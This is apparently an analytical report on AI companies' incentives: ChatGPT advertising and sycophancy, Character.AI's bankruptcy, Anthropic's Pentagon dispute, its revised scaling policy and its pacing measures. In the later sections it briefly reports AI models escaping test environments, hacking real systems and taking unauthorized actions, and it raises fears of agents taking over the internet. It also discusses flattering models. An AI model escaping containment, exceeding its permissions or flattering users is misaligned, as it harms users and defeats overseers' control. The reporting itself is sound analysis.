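- Users can turn off personalization, and OpenAI will always offer a version without ads.
- During the test, ads do not appear to users who OpenAI thinks are under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

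According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the user's current conversation, past chats and reactions to earlier ads. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

ChatGPT's advertising business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and operated in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put annualized revenue at $3 billion, or about 6% of the company's total. Huxiu points out that this figure scales up sales from a single day, Cyber Monday, which is one of the busiest of the year for online shopping. The rate before the holidays was $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar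 Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), and is probably a better guide to normal revenue.

Even $3 billion is only about $2.70 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, compared with the $240 a year a Plus subscriber pays. Meta earned nearly $50 in advertising for each of its daily users in 2024. If OpenAI earned that much from every free user, ads would bring in more than $50 billion a year, about as much as the company's total revenue now. That figure is probably too high, because weekly users spend less time on a service than daily ones, but the gap still gives OpenAI a strong reason to expand its advertising business.

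### How the way users pay changes the motive

A subscriber pays the same however much she uses ChatGPT, so OpenAI earns nothing more when she spends an extra hour talking to it. But OpenAI does want her to renew, which gives it some reason to encourage attachment to ChatGPT. When a user sees ads, each extra message gives OpenAI another chance to show one.

Ads make long conversations profitable only if each reply brings in more than it costs. Suppose a reply costs 0.2 cents and brings in 0.1 cents from ads on average. OpenAI then loses 0.1 cents on every extra message from a free user and has no financial reason to prolong the chat. If the cost falls to 0.02 cents, it gains 0.08 cents per message. Costs have been falling about 13-fold a year, so a company that loses money on long conversations today could profit from them a year later without changing its ads.

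OpenAI's rules partly address this problem by keeping ads away from mental health topics, so OpenAI should earn nothing directly from a conversation it recognizes as a crisis. But NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a chatbot can reliably pick out sensitive subjects among billions of personal questions. Brooks's conversations, for example, were about mathematics, which a chatbot might not recognize as sensitive.

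The rule against ads influencing answers stops a sponsor from buying a recommendation, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from making ChatGPT more agreeable so that people return. Only the promise about time spent covers that, and only partly, because a company can aim for more daily users, as OpenAI did in October 2025, without aiming for longer sessions. Outsiders can't check either promise without access to OpenAI's training methods and internal targets. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. That is mildly reassuring, but the April 2025 update had also done well on measures of user opinion.

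Competition didn't force OpenAI to carry ads. Search Engine Journal reported early in 2026 that Anthropic was marketing its refusal to run them and that Google had no current plans for ads in its Gemini assistant. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so early. Forgoing ads cost Google and Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Google already earns a lot from ads elsewhere and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI has by far the most to gain from showing ads to its free users.

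Ads also benefit users by paying for a service that many people couldn't afford, and OpenAI says ads let it offer free users better models and higher limits. OpenAI would have less reason to hold people's attention if it offered ChatGPT only by subscription, but that would exclude most of its users.

### Character.AI, where engagement was the product

Character.AI let users talk with invented characters, including friends and romantic partners. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2025 it had about 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of more than an hour a day on it.

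In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had taken his own life, sued Character.AI. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbot characters, and she blamed the product's design. A federal judge let most of her case go ahead in May 2025, and more families sued. That November Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

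Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, about 3% of its former value.

Character.AI had troubles besides the lawsuits and the ban on minors, so its case doesn't prove that harming users ruins a company. It lost its founders to Google in 2024, and it had never earned much from its users' time. Its annualized revenue in the summer of 2025 was about $30 million, or $1.50 per monthly user. The lawsuits and the ban probably hurt a business that was already weak.

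The bankruptcy also shows that liability can achieve little against a company with few assets. A sale for $32 million could not compensate many families for a death, even if every family won in court. The service will continue. Character.AI's statement on the auction says that adult users' data will go to the new owner, subject to the court's approval, but minors' accounts and data will not.

### Whether flattery drives users away

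A company that wants lasting profits arguably has good reason to avoid flattering or harming users. Users leave a chatbot they can't trust, and the families of people it harms can sue. According to Huxiu, Friar has said that trust is investors' greatest concern about OpenAI, ahead of how it will make money from free users.

The April update supports this argument. OpenAI withdrew it within days, long before anyone sued, because users complained about flattery that was absurd enough to notice. But the milder sycophancy of the March version caused less of an outcry and lasted for months.

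Customers' reaction to GPT-5 is evidence against the argument, because some of OpenAI's most loyal customers wanted the more flattering GPT-4o. Many found the newer, safer model cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o within days and kept it available until February 2026.

Serious harm is also too rare to show up in ordinary product tests. OpenAI estimates that about seven in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a company tested a new version on 10,000 people and that number doubled to 14, it could easily attribute the difference to chance, though it would readily detect a 5% rise in use. Losing the harmed users would also barely affect revenue.

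Liability has probably had some effect on OpenAI. The company announced parental controls within about a week of the Raines' lawsuit, although its safety team had been working on protections for vulnerable users since at least June. Damages alone may not change its priorities. If juries awarded $20 million for each of 50 deaths, OpenAI would owe $1 billion, about a week's revenue. A product change that raised revenue by 2% would bring in that much every year. The states' lawsuits could matter more, because a court can order a company to change its product.

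Lawsuits are also slow; the eight states sued nearly 18 months after the GPT-4o update. In a December 2026 memo, Brockman told staff to plan for the next six months instead of the next two years, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). The memo called weekly users a "proxy metric" that takes a second step to become revenue. Staff therefore have less reason to chase visits for their own sake, but ads can turn a visit into revenue the same day.

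## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Unlike most customers, a government that dislikes a company's terms can use its legal powers against the company as well as take its business elsewhere. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon responded by trying to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

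### The terms in dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules to let military users analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude. But it still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do or switch off a model the military had installed.

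In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. According to PPC Land, Amodei told CBS News that the company already supported about 98 to 99% of possible uses.

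In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each ban. He opposed mass surveillance because he thought the law allows too much of it. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent that. He opposed fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's AI too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer to work on making them more reliable.

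### The refusal and the punishment

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label that keeps companies out of military systems they might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it. He refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

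The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

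Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3, relying on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's central demand, that the military could use its models "for all lawful purposes", and the original contract mostly tied the limits to existing law and policy. On March 2, after widespread criticism, the two sides added stricter wording on surveillance.

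| | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's original contract | After March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Same |
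| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and has cleared staff involved | Same, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |

The March wording on surveillance comes close to what Anthropic had asked for. It covers the purchased data that worried Amodei, although it bans only "intentional" surveillance and begins with a statement that the limit is consistent with applicable law. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. He added that the public shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

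OpenAI's wording on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's, because it bans only what law or Pentagon policy already rules out. A critic told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had published would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published wording supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by its 2023 date, but the phrase about where policy "requires human control" has no date.

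OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and the contract allows only models that run in the cloud. This is a real obstacle, though a drone with a good data link might be able to take instructions from a model in a data center. OpenAI also keeps control of the software that screens the military's requests, so it may be able to detect misuse that Anthropic could not have seen.

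Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, according to Townhall. Some employees of the two companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The employees didn't stop OpenAI from taking the work, but their support for Anthropic may have made it harder for OpenAI to keep the original wording.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. One covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, passed in 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". This difference largely explains why the courts disagreed.

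Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model once it was installed, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary.

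Lin also thought the government hadn't acted as if it feared sabotage. Michael was still negotiating after he wrote the memo. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities, and according to news reports the National Security Agency began using it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that this could count as manipulation under the 2018 law even if Anthropic's motives were good. On the point about installed models, it answered that the Pentagon would want new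 versions and Anthropic would train each of them. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deception and subversion but not a contractor that openly enforces its own limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The evidence of past refusals was also thin. The best-known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

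Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Civilian agencies can still use Claude. Defense contractors can use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but not in Pentagon contracts. MeriTalk described the same split in April, after the courts' first decisions.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

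### Who should decide what the military may do

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces use AI within the law, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. If every supplier of software, aircraft and ammunition set its own limits on lawful use, commanders would have to work out which tools they could use in each operation. Private limits could also remain after the reasons for them had gone, and voters couldn't change them through an election.

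Two incidents made this concern more concrete for the Pentagon. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Few people would want a commander under attack to wait for a supplier's permission. The second incident followed the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Fortune (2026), an executive at the defense software company Palantir took an inquiry from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's role in the raid and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed any concerns, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection.

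These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but they don't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If the military can easily replace a supplier, that supplier has no real veto, but its refusal also achieves less.

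The argument for leaving these decisions to elected officials is also less simple where Congress has not legislated. It has not decided, for example, whether agencies may use AI to combine purchased data on millions of Americans. The limits on autonomous weapons come largely from Pentagon policy, which officials can change without asking Congress. An "any lawful use" clause would therefore let the Pentagon partly set the limits on its own conduct. Anthropic's bans put a private company's judgment where a law was missing, and that is a poor substitute. But Anthropic published its reasons, and Congress was free to legislate.

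### The cost to Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Particle News puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026 at about $14 billion, so losing the agreement would have cost the company less than 1% of that. Anthropic had previously given up more revenue when it cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei said cost it several hundred million dollars.

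Anthropic told the district court that the full restrictions it faced as punishment could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the most the agreement could pay in a year. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the designation, and investors were worried too. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the military.

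Lin's March injunction prevented most of this damage, so Anthropic's later growth doesn't show that the designation was harmless. Annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by early June, according to Particle News, and it kept rising. The September ruling has revived some of the risk. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for permitted work must still prove it keeps that work separate, and dropping Claude may be cheaper.

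In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, Nolan reports. It said customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company also warned that its positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A prospectus tends to list every risk that shareholders might later sue over, so these warnings don't show how likely the losses are.

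The gains are harder to measure. Support from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees suggests that the refusal was popular among the people Anthropic most wants to hire, but it doesn't show how many joined Anthropic. The refusal also fitted Anthropic's reputation for caution, which helps it sell to businesses. These benefits make a commercial motive possible. But Amodei knew about both of Hegseth's threats when he refused, and a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to risk billions of dollars for goodwill. Anthropic may have expected the courts to protect it, but it couldn't have been sure they would, and one later ruled against it.

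### What the refusal protected

By refusing, Anthropic avoided having to permit the two uses of its own models, but it did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. The Pentagon announced in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that by mid-June it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. It also said it would no longer depend on a single provider.

A refusal prevents a use only if every capable supplier refuses. If four suppliers could do the work and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. In practice, their choices affect one another. A popular refusal can make the next one easier, but a government threat to one supplier's business gives its rivals more reason to agree.

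Both effects may have influenced OpenAI. It accepted the Pentagon's contract, which counts against Amodei's idea that responsible conduct spreads from one lab to another. Yet four days after Amodei warned about purchased data, OpenAI's contract banned the use of such data for domestic surveillance. The public argument that Anthropic started probably helped secure that clause, so Americans may have gained some protection from a contract Anthropic didn't sign. OpenAI secured no contractual ban on autonomous weapons beyond existing law and policy.

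How much this matters depends on what the Pentagon would otherwise have done. OpenAI says the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use its models for it. If so, the limits mainly protect against a later change of policy.

OpenAI's limits may also be difficult to enforce. OpenAI controls and can update the software that screens the Pentagon's requests, which gives it more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. Under the September ruling, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without having a bad motive. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

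## Anthropic's promises to hold back its models

Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, but it has been less firm about limits on itself. In 2023 it promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, mainly because it expected its rivals to keep developing theirs, but it still delayed its next model nine months later.

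### The 2023 policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic was about to reach a level without the safeguards ready, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

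Anthropic's promises to hold back its models gave even a manager who cared only about revenue a reason to pay for safety work, because an unfinished safeguard would delay the next product.

The policy led Anthropic to apply its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. But Anthropic writes the policy itself, and eight days earlier it had relaxed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

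### What changed in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the automatic pause with a more conditional promise:

| | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay if Anthropic leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Dependence on rivals | None, except in an extreme emergency | Separate lists of what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do |
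| Public information | Results of tests against fixed thresholds | Regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic may miss |

Anthropic had hoped that other labs, and then governments, would adopt similar rules, but American politics had turned against regulation. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company acting alone couldn't provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the best-funded state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

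Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day, but their dispute was about contract terms that the scaling policy had never covered, so the two events may be unrelated.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that the change showed how unprepared society was for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

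The new promise also never requires a lab to delay if it is level with its rivals or unsure whether it is ahead, even though close races are the most dangerous in the simplest race models. In the new policy's defense, a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept was worth little to the public. The old promise also gave the company a reason to conclude that no model had crossed the line.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report's section on AI that automates AI research and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey on how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and how the questions were framed. METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it.

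### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other labs had made similar exceptions to their commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind made a broader reservation that February, writing that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The test in Meta's framework is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that merely matched a rival's might not count. Since October 2024, even Anthropic's policy had allowed lower safeguards if a careless rival had already created the danger.

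The argument for these clauses is that a second dangerous model adds little to the harm done by the first. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5%, and each further lab that drops its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Any one lab can say its half point hardly matters. If four labs reason this way, the chance rises to 7%, and none has a reason to be the first to restore its safeguards.

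The clauses may also apply often. Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of those models, and users can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves. With a lead that short, a lab could cite a rival's model under the clauses within about a year of reaching almost any threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

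In April 2026, six weeks after it weakened its policy, Anthropic held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying it was so good at hacking that a general release would be dangerous. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organizations access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. It called the program Project Glasswing and offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

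Some observers thought Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was short of compute, not because it was worried. The model was larger than Anthropic's earlier ones, and once the free credits ran out, participants paid five times as much per token as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. A lab that can't serve a model to everyone loses little by restricting it. Others suspected that Anthropic wanted publicity, as people had suspected of OpenAI in 2019 when it delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator that now looks harmless.

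The danger was real. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic may therefore have overstated the model's ability to find flaws, but its claim about exploiting them, the ability most relevant to attackers, held up.

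A shortage of compute is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A company with too few chips could have raised the price or opened a waiting list without choosing customers who defend software. But if Anthropic was short of chips, it would have given up little by limiting access. It was adding compute quickly that spring, so its release of a similar model two months later also fits this explanation.

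That model was Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale on June 9. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, and a company worried only about compute would not have needed them in that form. They let Anthropic sell the capability before the danger had passed. The nine weeks gave defenders only a short head start, because many organizations take months to install a fix.

Limited first releases have since become more common. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a restricted group of organizations before selling it widely. Amodei hopes for this kind of imitation, though OpenAI had its own reasons to limit the release after the attack on Hugging Face.

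### The September essay

Over the summer, models from several labs, including Anthropic, escaped test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. By September 1, it had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety rules were followed.

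According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs added to the pressure in late July by signing an open letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to pace (deliberately slow) AI development.

On September 12 Amodei adopted the employees' phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress might outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he saw as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet.

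He said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers would have learned little from extra time about the dangers of later ones. Current models already show many of those faults, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
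2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the first of the three steps, the one that doesn't slow it down. But the other two depend on the first, since no lab can trust a rival's promise to go slowly unless somebody can check that the rival is keeping it.

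In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would work inside the company, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture among Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

### What METR found

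METR's first major assessment with high access found that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company starting August 12, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

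The researchers compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many tests. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

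The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' are. The tests also favor tasks with clear answers, which much research lacks.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, since publishing methods for faster research would speed up the race. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and the public can't tell how much was redacted for each purpose. METR was free to publish its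 main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

The assessment also exposed a weakness in the revised scaling policy. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that greatly accelerates AI research. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

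In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. Competition gives a lab a reason to place a borderline estimate just below the threshold, and without METR's access the public would have seen only Anthropic's more reassuring assessment.

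### The November measures

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced several forms of restraint:

- It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment by then.
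- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capability research. It calls this an experiment.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers may matter more than the delay, because the first ones have no end date and the delay is due to end in January.

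Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but a discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 may have influenced it. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A model that can find such weaknesses is worth much more to a thief, which would help explain why Amodei gave the security of the model's weights as one of his two main reasons for waiting.

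A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its compute on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's embedded staff are also well placed to check how Anthropic used its chips.

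### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Gan also used, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the forecasters used a model of how AI speeds up its own development to compare when AI reaches certain levels of ability with and without the delay. The model's inputs are very uncertain, so the results vary widely around that median. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this particular delay.

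The effect is small because research continues during the wait. When pretraining starts in January, the new model will benefit from six more weeks of discoveries. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. As a rough illustration, if research goes 6% slower without that help, a 42-day wait sets it back by about 2.5 days.

Slowing the research itself would do more. These estimates use different end points, so they are only roughly comparable:

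| Measure | Estimated delay | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capability research | About 2 weeks | AI can do all AI research |
| | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI can do all AI research |
| | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all office work |
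| Cap of 15% on compute for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year | Runaway self-improvement |

The first five estimates are Lifland's, and the last is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It gives a similar explanation, that researchers go on using the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse. These results all rest on one forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't make it more likely to be right. The figures for waiting periods also assume that labs keep observing the waits throughout the period of rapid progress, which goes well beyond Anthropic's experiment.

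Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend it. That is still much shorter than the extra year or two he thought could greatly reduce the risk.

Delaying a model's sale can cost a company a lot and still postpone the danger very little, because the danger depends on research, and research didn't stop. By the earlier calculation for OpenAI, a model that goes on sale six weeks late while rivals keep to their schedules loses about 9 to 25% of its lifetime revenue, depending on how fast demand grows. Anthropic's loss should be smaller, because it can sell its existing models in the meantime and the delayed one will be better. Investors didn't seem worried, and the company's shares rose about 7% that morning.

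Lifland's estimate also covers only part of the delay's purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public gains even if its next model becomes dangerous on almost the same date.

### Whether rivals slowed down

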